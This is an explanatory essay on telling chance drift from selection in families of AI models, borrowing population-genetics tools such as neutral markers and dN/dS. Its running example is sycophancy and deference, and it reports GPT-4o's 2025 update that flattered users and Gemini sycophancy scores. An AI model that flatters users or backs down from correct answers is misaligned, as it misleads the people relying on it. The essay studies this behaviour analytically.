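# Tests for Telling Drift from Selection in AI Model Lineages

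## What do drift and selection mean for a family of AI models?

Most AI models descend from earlier ones. A developer copies an existing model and trains it further, trains a new model on an old one's answers, or repeats an earlier training recipe with more data. These models form a lineage, in which each inherits weights, data, outputs or a training recipe from an earlier one. Behaviour changes along the lineage, often without anyone planning it. Population geneticists, who study how traits spread, have spent about a century developing ways to distinguish two sources of such change. In drift, a trait becomes common by chance, while in selection it becomes common because variants that have it, or have something linked to it, leave more descendants.

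Suppose a company releases four versions of a chat model. An outsider later asks all four the same questions and objects to every correct answer. Version one backs down 10% of the time, version two 14%, version three 19% and version four 25%. Backing down under pressure is a disposition, which is a model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way. Here it is an unmeasured disposition, because nobody at the company tested for it before any release or picked a version for it.

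Under drift, the company trains several candidates for each release, which differ slightly in deference because training involves random numbers. It chooses among them on grounds unrelated to deference, and three times in a row the chosen candidate happens to be a little more deferential than its parent. Under selection, the candidates differ for the same reason, but the more deferential ones tend to be chosen, perhaps because test users enjoy them more or because deference comes with better instruction-following, which the company does check. Biologists would usually consider only these two explanations, but AI requires a third, directed change, which is a consistent shift that enters while developers are making a model, before they choose among variants. If the company's paid raters preferred agreeable answers, for example, training on their ratings would make every candidate for version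 two more deferential than version one, and it would hardly matter which candidate the company picked.

These explanations can all be true at once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the update made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, a directed change that probably amplified the shift. Selection followed when the company showed the finished candidate to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and launched it partly on that result, despite the doubts of some expert testers. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. Users' preferences therefore probably influenced the model twice, through the training signal and through the decision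 to launch. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days after the launch.

Drift and selection differ in what causes unequal reproduction. The philosopher John Beatty described drift in 1984 as indiscriminate sampling, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates the idea with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A large draw will roughly match the urn's mix of colours, but a small one may look quite different, and if each draw sets the mix for the next urn, the proportions change randomly over time. If the person can see the balls and prefers red, the sampling is discriminate, which is selection. The philosopher Roberta Millstein later tightened the definition to say that heritable differences between individuals are causally relevant to differences in their reproductive success in selection, but causally irrelevant in drift. On this reading,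 the terms refer to processes rather than outcomes, so an unlikely result of selection is still selection.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) offers a theory of directed change. It compares populations whose members' behaviour is fixed from birth, so that only the shares of each type can change, with "Lamarckian" populations, whose members learn and pass on what they learned. The fixed kind can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best behaviour starts out rare, because selection can only multiply what already exists. Learning removes that limit. This suggests a rough way to recognise directed change in the deferential family. If deference jumps in a single generation to a level that no candidate would have reached by accident, that looks more like directed change than a choice among siblings. The distinction is less clear in what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution,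 where an AI system makes several variants of itself and keeps the best, because the system is both directing the change and selecting among the results.

### How one model descends from another

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining sets them, starting from random values, by having the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. A freshly pretrained model therefore inherits no weights, but it usually inherits its predecessor's architecture, much of its data and the code that cleaned the data. It can also pick up habits from older models, because text that models generate ends up in later training sets, as Dalla Riva (2026) points out in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*.

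Fine-tuning continues training from existing weights on a smaller, more targeted set of examples. The child starts as an exact copy of the parent, so traits that the new examples don't affect tend to survive. In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher's outputs and can pick up its behaviour without inheriting its weights. This can happen between companies, so distillation allows horizontal transfer, the spread of a trait between separate lineages. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, and gives the child several parents. A developer may also reuse an old recipe on a new base model, with the same reward signals, instructions to raters and launch tests. If the recipe produces deference, deference will return in each release even though no weights carry over from the last.

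One release often combines several of these routes. OpenAI describes fine-tuning a pretrained base model on ideal answers that humans or existing models wrote, then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and training makes highly rated ones more likely. Such a model may get its weights from one ancestor, its example answers from another and its reward signals from a third.

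This complicates the idea of a generation, which means one step of inheritance (a fine-tune, a distillation, or a new release built on the last). OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of its launch, each with new post-training. If every update started from the same base model, the five are sisters in their weights, and only their training recipes form a line of descent. If each started from the one before, they are five generations. A steady rise in deference would mean different things in the two cases. If the updates are sisters, an accident in the second one's weights could not have passed to the third, so the rise would have to come from the recipe or from repeated choices.

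### The conditions for selection

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for selection, which Arthur (2026) quotes in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. Individuals must differ in their traits, different traits must bring different rates of survival and reproduction, and there must be inheritance, meaning a correlation between parents and offspring in what each contributes to future generations.

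Dalla Riva gives the most careful translation of these conditions to language models. The organism is a whole trained model, with its weights frozen at deployment. Reproduction is fine-tuning, distillation or next-generation training, and mutation covers changes to architecture, data or reward. The many small adjustments inside a single training run count as development, like the growth of an embryo, rather than evolution. On this view, OpenAI's thumbs-up reward belongs with directed change because it shaped one organism as it developed, even though reinforcement learning also favours some responses over others.

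*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that one of the conditions, heritable variation, "is not naturally present in modern AI systems", since many models are monolithic and cannot generate variants, and it proposes adding mutations on purpose. This is right about a finished model, whose copies are identical, but it seems wrong about a family of models. Developers train many candidates, OpenAI tests many minor adjustments separately before combining them, and outsiders fine-tune open models in many different ways. However, companies seldom publish the candidates they reject, so the variation that matters most for selection is the hardest to observe.

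A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's weights almost trivially, while a new release built on an old recipe inherits more loosely. But Dalla Riva's condition, that descendants inherit "substantial structure" from parents, is weaker than what the deferential family requires, which is that differences in deference between siblings pass to their descendants. A child could inherit its parent's architecture, tokenizer and most of its weights while a new round of training resets its deference completely. One could test this by putting two candidates, one more deferential than the other, through the next version's training and seeing whether the gap survives. If it does not, choosing the more deferential candidate changes that release but does not affect its descendants.

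For selection, unequal reproduction has to depend on the trait, or on something linked to it. It is not enough that a few models have a great many descendants and most have none. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes small language models that could copy themselves with heritable variation, but in which selection had still not been observed. The minimal ancestor already copied itself too well for any improvement to show, so the experimenters had to build a deliberately poor replicator to leave room for improvement.

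All three conditions can hold when an experimenter controls which models reproduce. Dalla Riva ran a population of microgpt models, which are tiny transformers (the type of network behind most language models). Their heritable trait was the share of bracket-containing program code in their training text, and models that were better at telling balanced brackets from scrambled ones were more likely to reproduce. The average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89 in 25 generations. The cause of the rise is known because Dalla Riva wrote the reproduction rule. The paper describes its assumptions as "more plausible in controlled microgpt populations than in commercial LLM markets". It names three things that would break the theory, all of them common in the AI industry: fitness that depends heavily on which other models are around, a market whose demands shift quickly, and engineers who change what the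 models are for.

The paper also distinguishes the tasks a model is trained on, which involve predicting text, from the benchmarks, user preferences and deployment that determine which lineages continue. A trait that barely affects performance in training can strongly affect whether a lineage continues. Deference, for example, may do little to help a model predict text but do a lot to raise its ratings from users.

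### Individuals, generations and offspring

The unit can also be an AI instance instead of a whole model. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat each instance as an individual and define it as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year, and offspring are the instances carried into the next cycle. Under these definitions, a model that doubles its share of the world's computers doubles its population, even if no new model is created.

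The choice of what to count matters a great deal for drift, because chance changes small populations more than large ones. If we count running copies, a popular model has a population in the thousands or millions, and chance should average out. If we count models, the company in the example chose among perhaps a dozen candidates, three times, so luck could have strongly affected the result. For dispositions, the second count is surely closer to the truth. A million copies of version three all carry the same weights, so they aren't independent samples. Their deference was settled once, when the company picked that candidate.

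The length of a generation can also change results. In one version of Lo and Zhao's model, the share of effort that a lineage devotes to helping humans can never exceed p/c, where p is the chance of a disaster in each cycle and c is the fraction of resources that helping uses. Both are measured per cycle, so the ceiling depends on how one defines a generation, as Lo and Zhao acknowledge in a footnote.

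Reproductive success causes the most trouble. Suppose version three had come out in two sibling forms, A and B, with A the more deferential, and suppose the records looked like this:

| Measure of success | A (more deferential) | B (less deferential) | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded copies | 50,000 | 50,000 | No selection on deference |
| Conversations per month | 9 million | 3 million | Selection for deference |
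| Fine-tunes by other developers | 50 | 200 | Selection against deference |
| Parent of version four | No | Yes | One event, which a coin toss could explain |

The verdict changes from row to row even though the models stay the same. (Each verdict also assumes that deference, or something tied to it, caused the gap.) *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) offers a way to decide between the verdicts. In its model, evolution depends on fitness, defined as the number of descendants a program has, and a program's usefulness matters only so far as it affects that number. Downloads and conversations may well lead to reproduction, as when a company builds its next release on whatever users liked, but by this standard they are not reproduction themselves. The same is true of benchmark scores, which Dalla Riva's table lists as fitness.

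For testing dispositions, it makes sense to treat each whole trained model as an individual, including unreleased candidates. A generation is one step of inheritance, and reproductive success is the number of models that directly inherit from a given one. For open models, that means counting derivatives, which family trees on the model-sharing site Hugging Face partly record. Inside a company, it mostly means being the parent of the next release, which only one model can be. These two measures should stay separate because they can give opposite results, as A and B show.

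Arthur argues that a single system can adapt without belonging to a population, so long as it varies, some of its states last longer than others, and each state resembles the recent ones. He borrows Richard Dawkins's example of a lock with 23 lettered wheels. Guessing whole combinations at one per second would take around 10^25 years, but keeping each correct letter takes about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and nothing reproduces. A company works in much the same way when it keeps revising one model, undoing the changes that users complain about and leaving the rest. OpenAI, for example, began reversing GPT-4o's sycophantic update after only a few days. But the tests from population genetics compare variants with one another, so anyone using them still has to count the rejected candidates.

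### Chance as the hypothesis to reject

Biologists now treat chance as the starting assumption, but until the 1960s many expected selection to keep nearly every protein in one best form. Then a new laboratory technique, gel electrophoresis, let them measure protein variation directly, and in 1966 Richard Lewontin and Jack Hubby estimated that a quarter to a third of the genes in one fruit fly species came in more than one form. Biologists also found that protein differences between species grew steadily with time, which would be odd if each change were an adaptation to particular circumstances.

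The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed the neutral theory in 1968. As J. K. Pritchard recounts it in the textbook chapter *Natural Selection III. Genome-wide extent of selection*, the theory holds that most new mutations are either harmful or roughly neutral. Selection removes the harmful ones, and most of the changes that become permanent are neutral ones that spread by chance. Kimura accepted that adaptation occurs but held that it accounts for a tiny fraction of molecular change.

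The neutral theory was useful because it predicted a number. A population of N animals has 2N copies of each gene. If each copy mutates with probability μ per generation, 2Nμ new mutations appear each generation on average. A neutral mutation eventually takes over the whole population with a probability equal to its starting frequency, 1/(2N). The product of these is μ, so neutral changes accumulate at that rate whatever the population's size. The same arithmetic works for models. If a company trains ten candidates, each with a 2% chance of some new and irrelevant quirk, and picks one without regard to the quirk, the lineage acquires it with probability 10 × 0.02 × 1/10, or 2%. Training a hundred candidates would not change that probability. A quirk that turned up far more often in the chosen models than in the candidates would need another explanation.

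Tomoko Ohta argued from 1973 that many mutations are only nearly neutral. Selection has little effect on a mutation when 4Ns is below about 1, where N is the population size and s is the mutation's advantage. In a population of ten, that covers any advantage under 2.5%. Similarly, when a company chooses among a dozen candidates, luck may outweigh a slight preference for deferential models. The preference could therefore exist even if a test failed to reject chance.

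There is also reason to be cautious about applying the null hypothesis of drift to AI. Decades of data support it in biology, but nobody has shown that most behavioural changes in model families are neutral. Engineers constantly steer models, so directed change is probably a better first guess than drift for any large shift. Rejecting chance therefore leaves two explanations, selection and deliberate steering, where a geneticist would usually have only selection.

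The four rising scores in the deferential family do not even get that far. If deference were equally likely to go up or down at each release, it would rise all three times with probability 1/8. That might sound mildly suggestive, until one remembers that the outsider could have tested for flattery, risk-taking, verbosity or anything else. Among forty dispositions that wander at random, about five should rise at every step, and those are the ones people notice. (How far a score should wander is a separate matter, for which geneticists use the Wright–Fisher model of random sampling.)

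An irregular series is no easier to interpret. Millstein (2006), in *Discussion of “Four Case Studies on Chance in Evolution”*, plots a gene variant's frequency rising and falling irregularly over the generations. Random sampling in a small population would produce that curve, but so would selection in a changing environment that favours the variant for a while and then disfavours it.

Google's Gemini models provide a real example of a trait score that rose and then fell across generations. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored their sycophancy from 1 to 5, using 350 prompts designed to invite it. The Flash models averaged 1.43 in generation 2.0, 1.71 in generation 2.5 and 1.53 in generation 3.0. Luck, a reward signal that Google introduced and then corrected, or shifts in user tastes between launches could have produced this pattern. A Gemini model also did the scoring, which adds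 some doubt about the numbers, though Keough found that it scored its own generation slightly more harshly than the others.

Pooling more models does not help much in telling drift from selection. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward greater sycophancy over time. This result does not rule out selection, because the trend would also be flat if users' ratings pushed sycophancy up in training (directed change) and reviewers rejected the most sycophantic candidates before launch (selection).

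## Which features of a model could serve as a neutral yardstick?

Judging whether a rise in deference from 10% to 25% is fast or slow requires comparing it with something else that changed over the same releases for no particular reason. Geneticists can make this kind of comparison with DNA. A gene encodes a protein in codons, groups of three DNA letters that each stand for an amino acid. There are 61 of these codons but only 20 amino acids, so many changes to the DNA leave the protein unchanged. For example, swapping GGC for GGT is a synonymous change because both stand for glycine. Changing GCC to ACC replaces alanine with threonine, which is a nonsynonymous change.

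Natural selection works mainly on proteins. Álvarez-Carretero, Kapli and Yang (2023) explain in *Beginner's Guide on the Use of PAML to Detect Positive Selection* that the rate of synonymous changes, which leave the protein unaltered, can therefore serve as a reference point for whether selection has sped up or slowed down nonsynonymous changes, which alter it. The two rates can differ greatly. In *Identifying Patterns of Selection at Synonymous Sites in a Pseudomonas Phylogeny*, Alonso Morales, Bailey and colleagues (2026) traced a gene for glucose transport through 258 strains of bacteria. They inferred an average of 11 changes at the 605 positions where any change alters the protein, compared with 275 at 100 positions where no change alters it.

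Comparing synonymous and nonsynonymous changes works because the same copying errors produce both, and both occur in the same genes, often one letter apart. *Mutation saturation for fitness effects at human CpG sites* states that the comparison assumes the two kinds of site have similar mutation rates and histories of descent. If they do, the main remaining difference is that synonymous changes barely affect survival.

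A neutral marker in a model would need similar properties:

- The training that produces dispositions should also produce the marker, from the same data and random numbers.
- Children should inherit the marker by the same route as dispositions.
- The marker should have no effect on which models people launch, keep or build on.
- It should differ among siblings and change now and then between generations, and a tester should be able to measure it the same way in every model.

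### Changes to the weights

A neural network passes signals through layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum on through its outgoing weights. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore has 1,000! equivalent arrangements, a number with more than 2,500 digits.

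Some networks also allow rescaling. A ReLU neuron outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists other changes that preserve the function, such as adding a neuron with zero outgoing weights, or duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

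These changes are clearly neutral. No user or benchmark could tell the versions apart by their behaviour, so nobody could prefer one. For neuron order, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) show something stronger in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Under common training methods, shuffling the neurons and then training gives the same result as training and then shuffling, so even the descendants of a shuffled model behave like those of its unshuffled twin. (Rescaling carries no such guarantee, because ordinary training takes different steps when the weights have different sizes.)

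Neuron order is a poor yardstick because training does not change it. The random numbers at the start of pretraining determine the order, and it persists through fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues use this persistence to detect ancestry. Their tests identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models with the Llama 2 architecture. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after it split from Llama 2.

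If the four versions in the deferential family descend from one another by fine-tuning, their neuron order has probably not changed. If the company retrained one of them from scratch, its order changed completely in a single step. Neuron order is a good record of which model descends from which, but it doesn't measure behavioural change, so we can't use it in either case to estimate how far behaviour should have drifted by chance.

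Small weight changes with no measurable effect are an imperfect neutral yardstick, although training produces small changes in enormous numbers and child models inherit them. Weights don't divide into functional and neutral ones as neatly as DNA positions do. A fine-tune that makes a model more deferential may consist of millions of tiny adjustments, none of which would matter alone. Even synonymous DNA mutations can have a larger combined effect than expected. *Mutations to Less-Preferred Synonymous Codons in a Highly Expressed Gene* (Hauber, Grogan and DeBry, 2016) reports that five of them in one *E. coli* gene lowered fitness by about 19%, compared with the 7% or so predicted from their separate effects.

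Whether a change has "no measurable effect" also depends on what one measures. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) puts the neutral share of major ablations, which remove or alter part of a design, at 0.19. But a change can leave performance unchanged and still shift a disposition that nobody tested. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, put 96 simple prompts to a Nemotron model through a commercial service, and again to a local copy with its weights stored at lower precision. The two copies had the same favourite answer for only 58 prompts. The setups may have differed in other ways too, so this is weak evidence about the effect of lower precision, but it does show that two copies that count as the same model can easily give different answers.

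### Inert text

Some training text, such as licence notices, page footers and random identifiers, does not affect what a model does for its users. A developer who reuses a data set passes this text on, and a tester can check whether a model still completes a given string. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a story that the models copied but never used drifted. The story was not strictly neutral, because deletions reduced the resources needed to copy it.

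Commercial models would bring further problems. Developers filter their data to improve their models, so a model that has lost its junk text is probably also better made. Larger models memorise more, so the marker would partly measure size, which surely affects adoption. Unrelated lineages can also pick up the same footers from the web, where they are common. Inert text might still work for a developer who plants known strings and keeps good records, but it would be of little use to an outsider with four old chat models.

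### Arbitrary choices

The closest match to a synonymous codon is probably a choice among equally good answers. Oak and elm are both correct answers to "Name a tree", just as GGC and GGT both code for glycine. The training that shapes a model's deference also shapes which tree it tends to name, and a child model inherits both in the same weights. A company is unlikely to release a model because it says oak. Outsiders can also put the question to closed models, whose weights they never see. *PhyloLM* (2024) already uses such answers to reconstruct family trees of language models, treating prompts as genes and the tokens that models produce in response as alleles, the variants of a gene.

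Parikh's census examined these choices in 105 models from more than twenty developers, released over five years. The design called for each model to answer each of 96 prompts eight times, with no other instructions. Ninety-five prompts named a category ("Name a tree. Reply with one word only."), and one asked the model to pick any word. Parikh counted exact matches, so no AI judge had to decide which answers were alike.

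When models could pick any word in the language, 46% of their answers were "serendipity". Oak made up 95% of the trees they named and hammer 95% of the tools, and in 28 of the 96 categories a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. The answers should have been spread much more widely if nothing favoured one over another. The models' answers were also more concentrated than those of surveyed American students in 18 of 20 comparable categories. Among the students, 31% named oak first.

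Word frequency does not explain the favourites. Only 14 categories had a top answer that was also the highest-frequency word among the models' answers, and "serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. Small or unusual models do not explain the favourites either, since the 87 models from major labs agreed slightly more than the full group did.

To compare individual models, Parikh calculated each one's surprisal, the average of −log₂ p over its answers, where p is the share of all other models' answers that match the one given. An answer scores 1 bit if half of the other models' answers match it and 3 bits if an eighth do. A small correction keeps the score finite when no other model gives the same answer. Scores ran from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Phi-4.

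Some results are encouraging for use as a yardstick. The measurement is repeatable, since 41 models gave nearly the same spread of answers in July as in September and October, with differences about as small as those between two random halves of the same data. The answers also change between generations even when the pretrained base stays the same. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base, but their favourites differ in 40 of the 96 categories, and surprisal doubled from 1.61 to 3.23. Much of the increase came from more scattered answers, and the gap narrowed when Parikh asked for each model's single most likely answer.

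There are also signs of inheritance, but they are hard to detect because unrelated models can easily agree on an unusual answer. Models that avoid the favourite mostly choose the same runner-up (mustard takes 91% of the condiment answers that aren't ketchup). Once Parikh allowed for how often each model avoids the favourite and how far down the list it goes, none of the 5,460 pairs stood out. The test had little power for single pairs, so Parikh also pooled them by family. Relatives then shared more rare answers than non-relatives. The gap was 6.01 on a scale that gives rarer matches more weight, compared with 2.66 when similarly rare words were redrawn at random. For 56 of 93 models, the nearest match was a relative, against about 43 expected. Related models do seem to share some rare word choices, though the cause could be shared data or training recipes as well as inherited weights.

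### The trend across releases

A neutral marker should not tend to change in any particular direction. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that when models partly rewrite a body of text each generation, a neutral token's expected frequency in the next generation equals its current frequency.

Parikh looked for a trend in surprisal across 58 models from six lineages (Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek). Surprisal fell with release order (correlation −0.27), so newer models tended to give more conventional answers. When Parikh shuffled the release order within each lineage 20,000 times, a correlation that strong appeared in about 4% of the shuffles (permutation test, p = 0.042). The fall was steepest in Gemini, from 2.11 bits for 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for 3.6 Flash. Claude's scores also fell until its fifth generation, when several models scored higher again, including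 Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98.

However, those two Gemini models differ in tier as well as age, since Pro is a flagship and Flash a smaller, cheaper model. When Parikh compared models only within the same tier, the correlation weakened to −0.12 (p = 0.42), which could easily be due to chance. A decline remained within tiers for GPT, Gemini Flash, Grok and Qwen's flagships, while Claude's flagships showed an increase. The trend is clear again without Claude (−0.40, p = 0.014), but Parikh chose to exclude it after seeing the data. Parikh interprets the results as a decline in four of the six lineages and a reversal in Claude, with no general law.

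This seems like weak evidence against neutrality. If each lineage were equally likely to rise or fall, four or more of the six would fall about a third of the time. The permutation test also doesn't quite test for drift, because it assumes the scores could have come in any order if there were no trend. Under drift, each release starts from its parent's score, so neighbouring releases have similar scores and a lineage can move far in one direction by chance. Drift would therefore produce a correlation of −0.27 more often than the shuffles did.

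### Where the shared answers come from

The developers of some open models publish a copy after each stage of training, so Parikh could see when the common answers appear. The stages after pretraining are, in order, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning (RL). The table gives surprisal in bits, with the share of answers that match the field's favourite in brackets.

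| Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 (23%) | 2.44 (54%) | 2.18 (58%) | 2.15 (57%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 (25%) | 3.74 (37%) | 3.36 (43%) | 3.26 (42%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 (5%) | 5.62 (22%) | 5.75 (19%) | 5.92 (18%) |

SFT accounts for most of the move towards the common answers. Part of this is just the model learning to answer questions, since pretrained models tend to continue the text instead. Parikh therefore also looked at the probabilities models assign to the field's top six or so answers in each category. Pretrained models already gave the most common of these the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected from random guessing. SFT mostly seems to entrench a preference that pretraining has already created.

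The pretrained OLMo 3.1 32B never gave "serendipity" in 199 answers, but after SFT it was the top answer at 14%. DPO then reduced it to 7%, and RL to 2%. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of those, the model calls an invented tool that supplies random words, and the tool returns "serendipity" most often. Parikh treats this as a correlation, not a demonstrated cause.

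Most of the convergence is therefore directed change, but the marker may still be usable. Mutation in DNA is biased too, and the yardstick still works if the bias affects synonymous and nonsynonymous changes equally. There is less reason to expect such equal effects in models. Fine-tuning data could push a model towards oak without affecting how easily it backs down, or the reverse.

The choice of categories also matters. If nearly every model says oak when asked for a tree, that marker can hardly change, and any rise in deference will look fast by comparison. Virtues and reptiles would make better markers because their top answers account for only 23% and 27% of responses. The wording and settings have to stay fixed. Diamond makes up 30% of the answers for "a gemstone" but 88% for "a precious stone", and of the 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers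 with it on.

Selection could also act on these choices directly. Parikh cites earlier research in which AI judges and reward models (which score answers during training) favored the most common outputs. If a company uses an AI judge to compare candidate models for release, the judge may pick the one with more conventional answers, and answering "oak" would then no longer be neutral.

### Testing a marker

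Biologists have had the same problem with synonymous changes. A 2022 experiment suggested that 70% of synonymous changes in 21 yeast genes affected fitness, about the same share as for nonsynonymous changes. Kruglyak, Beyer and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *Insufficient evidence for non-neutrality of synonymous mutations*, and the original team later conceded that it had overestimated the size of the effects, but not their frequency. In *Synonymous mutations in essential genes infrequently produce fitness effects*, Rao, Sokirniy and colleagues (2026) tested 8,558 potential synonymous changes in human cells and found that they affected growth about 38 times less often than changes that replaced an amino acid.

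Alonso Morales and colleagues found strong constraint at about 8% of the synonymous positions they examined. They call the usual approach "tautological" because researchers look for departures from neutrality by comparing sites with others that they have only assumed to be neutral. In animals, researchers can partly avoid this problem by using pseudogenes, broken genes that no longer do anything, but bacteria have too little spare DNA for this. A yardstick doesn't have to be perfect, since 38 times less often is good enough for many purposes, but somebody has to measure how imperfect it is.

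The most direct way to check that a marker is neutral is to compete the marked version against the unmarked one. To tell two strains apart by eye, Hauber and colleagues disabled a gene for digesting the sugar arabinose, which changes the colour of the colonies on a test plate. They grew marked and unmarked bacteria together, for about 105 doublings in the longest trials, and found a relative fitness of 1.0009 ± 0.0021, where 1 means no difference. By the same method, they found that three of their five synonymous changes reduced fitness by more than 2%. One of these, from CTG to CTA, reduced fitness at one position but was harmless six codons away, which suggests that each marker needs its own test.

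A company could run a similar competition between two copies of one model, after lightly fine-tuning one to name a different gemstone. It would put both through its usual launch tests and see whether users, raters or automatic judges preferred either. Detecting a preference as slight as 51 to 49 takes about 20,000 comparisons, which the company could collect quickly if its chatbot were popular. The fine-tuning might accidentally change other behaviour, so fine-tuning several copies separately would be safer.

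Outsiders can check whether the marker predicts adoption. If the marker is neutral and 30% of the candidates for each release answer "diamond" to a question about gemstones, then about 30% of the chosen models should too, over many releases. For open models, one could check whether those that answer "diamond" have more derivatives than siblings of the same size and age that don't. Without that matching, a difference between flagships and small models could easily be mistaken for selection on the gemstone answer.

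Hitchhiking complicates this check. In *The First Steps of Adaptation of Escherichia coli to the Gut*, 15 mice received equal mixtures of yellow and cyan bacteria that were otherwise identical. In some mice one colour rose and then the other replaced it, presumably because beneficial mutations appeared in first one group and then the other. Fine-tuned models inherit their weights whole, so a favourite gemstone is always inherited along with whatever made its model successful. Comparing several lineages helps. If diamond spreads in one lineage and ruby in another, each probably just happened to be inherited with something beneficial. If diamond spreads in nearly all of them, it is not safe to treat it as neutral.

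Another option is to remove selection. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) does this with computer programs that a language model repeatedly rewrites, so any direction in the changes must come from the rewriting. With a model family, an experimenter could train several seed replicates in each generation, using the same recipe and data but different random numbers, and pick the next parent at random. If the answers still move towards oak, the recipe is responsible, and the experimenter knows how much of a trend to expect without selection.

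A marker that is neutral in one setting may not be neutral in another. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* explains that the ability to digest arabinose is neutral in a long-running *E. coli* experiment because the bacteria's food contains no arabinose. Similarly, frequent use of the word "serendipity" may be neutral in a coding assistant but not in a tool for writing fiction, whose users could get tired of it. Publishing a marker might also change how developers treat it. Parikh predicts that models released after the census will give more varied answers, or say "serendipity" less, than the earlier trend would suggest. Anyone who wants a yardstick to last should probably keep private some of the probes, the fixed questions put to every model.

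## Can a ratio of functional to neutral change reveal selection?

A tester who has a good neutral marker can compare its rate of change with that of a disposition. If the disposition changes much faster or slower than the marker over the same generations, chance alone probably isn't responsible. Geneticists make this comparison with dN/dS, the rate of nonsynonymous change divided by the rate of synonymous change. The equivalent for models is a functional-to-neutral ratio, the rate of change in features that may matter for a model's survival divided by the rate in neutral markers.

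### How dN/dS works

Raw counts of changes are misleading because most random changes to a gene alter the protein. *Practical Approaches for Detecting Selection in Microbial Genomes* explains that geneticists adjust for what they would expect without selection by counting the "sites" where each kind of change could occur. In the glycine codon GGC, any change to the third letter keeps the same amino acid and any change to either of the first two replaces it, so GGC has one synonymous site and two nonsynonymous ones. In TTT, only one of the three possible changes to the third letter is synonymous, so TTT has one-third of a synonymous site and two and two-thirds nonsynonymous ones.

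The bacterial glucose gene that Alonso Morales and colleagues traced had 0.018 changes per nonsynonymous position and 2.75 per synonymous position, so the ratio is about 0.007. Dividing the raw counts, 11 and 275, would have given 0.04, about six times too high.

Counting sites gets harder when some mutations are more common than others. Swaps between T and C, or between A and G, usually happen more often than other swaps, and at the third letter of a codon they are also more likely to be silent. Yang and Nielsen (2000), in *Estimating Synonymous and Nonsynonymous Substitution Rates Under Realistic Evolutionary Models*, point out that methods treating all swaps as equally likely count too few synonymous sites. For one haemoglobin gene in humans and orangutans, different assumptions about mutation produce ratios from 0.07 to 0.21.

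The next step is to count the differences between two sequences. This is easy if two codons differ by one letter, but if they differ by two, the count can depend on which letter changed first. In an example from Yang and Nielsen, a codon is TTA in humans and CTC in orangutans, both of which code for leucine. If the change went through TTC, it involved two nonsynonymous steps, from leucine to phenylalanine and back. If it went through CTA, both steps were silent. Nonsynonymous changes are rare in these genes, so Yang and Nielsen give the silent route 98.9% of the weight. Equal weights would have added one nonsynonymous change to the count instead of 0.022.

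Finally, geneticists correct for repeated change. A site that changes twice shows at most one difference, and a site that changes and then changes back shows none. In the glucose gene, each synonymous position changed 2.75 times on average across the family tree, but a comparison of two strains could never show more than one difference per position. The simplest correction assumes that every swap between letters is equally likely. If a fraction p of sites differ, the estimated number of changes per site is

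d = −¾ ln(1 − 4p/3).

The correction raises 0.09 only to 0.096, but 0.30 to 0.38. Without it, the faster rate is underestimated more, which moves the ratio towards 1.

To interpret the result, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2008), in *The Population Genetics of dN/dS*, review how Kimura's calculation for neutral changes extends to changes that affect survival. In a population of N individuals with one copy of each gene, a new mutation with an advantage s takes over with a probability of about 2s/(1 − e^(−2Ns)), compared with 1/N for a neutral one. If both kinds arise equally often per site, dividing the first probability by the second gives

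dN/dS = 2Ns/(1 − e^(−2Ns)).

The ratio is 1 when s is zero, about 2.3 when Ns is 1, about 0.31 when Ns is −1, and below 0.01 when Ns is −4. A ratio below 1 therefore suggests purifying selection, which removes changes because the existing version works better, while a ratio above 1 suggests positive selection, which favours new versions. A ratio near 1 fits neutral change, but it can also be the average of positive selection at some sites and purifying selection at others.

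### An invented example with probes

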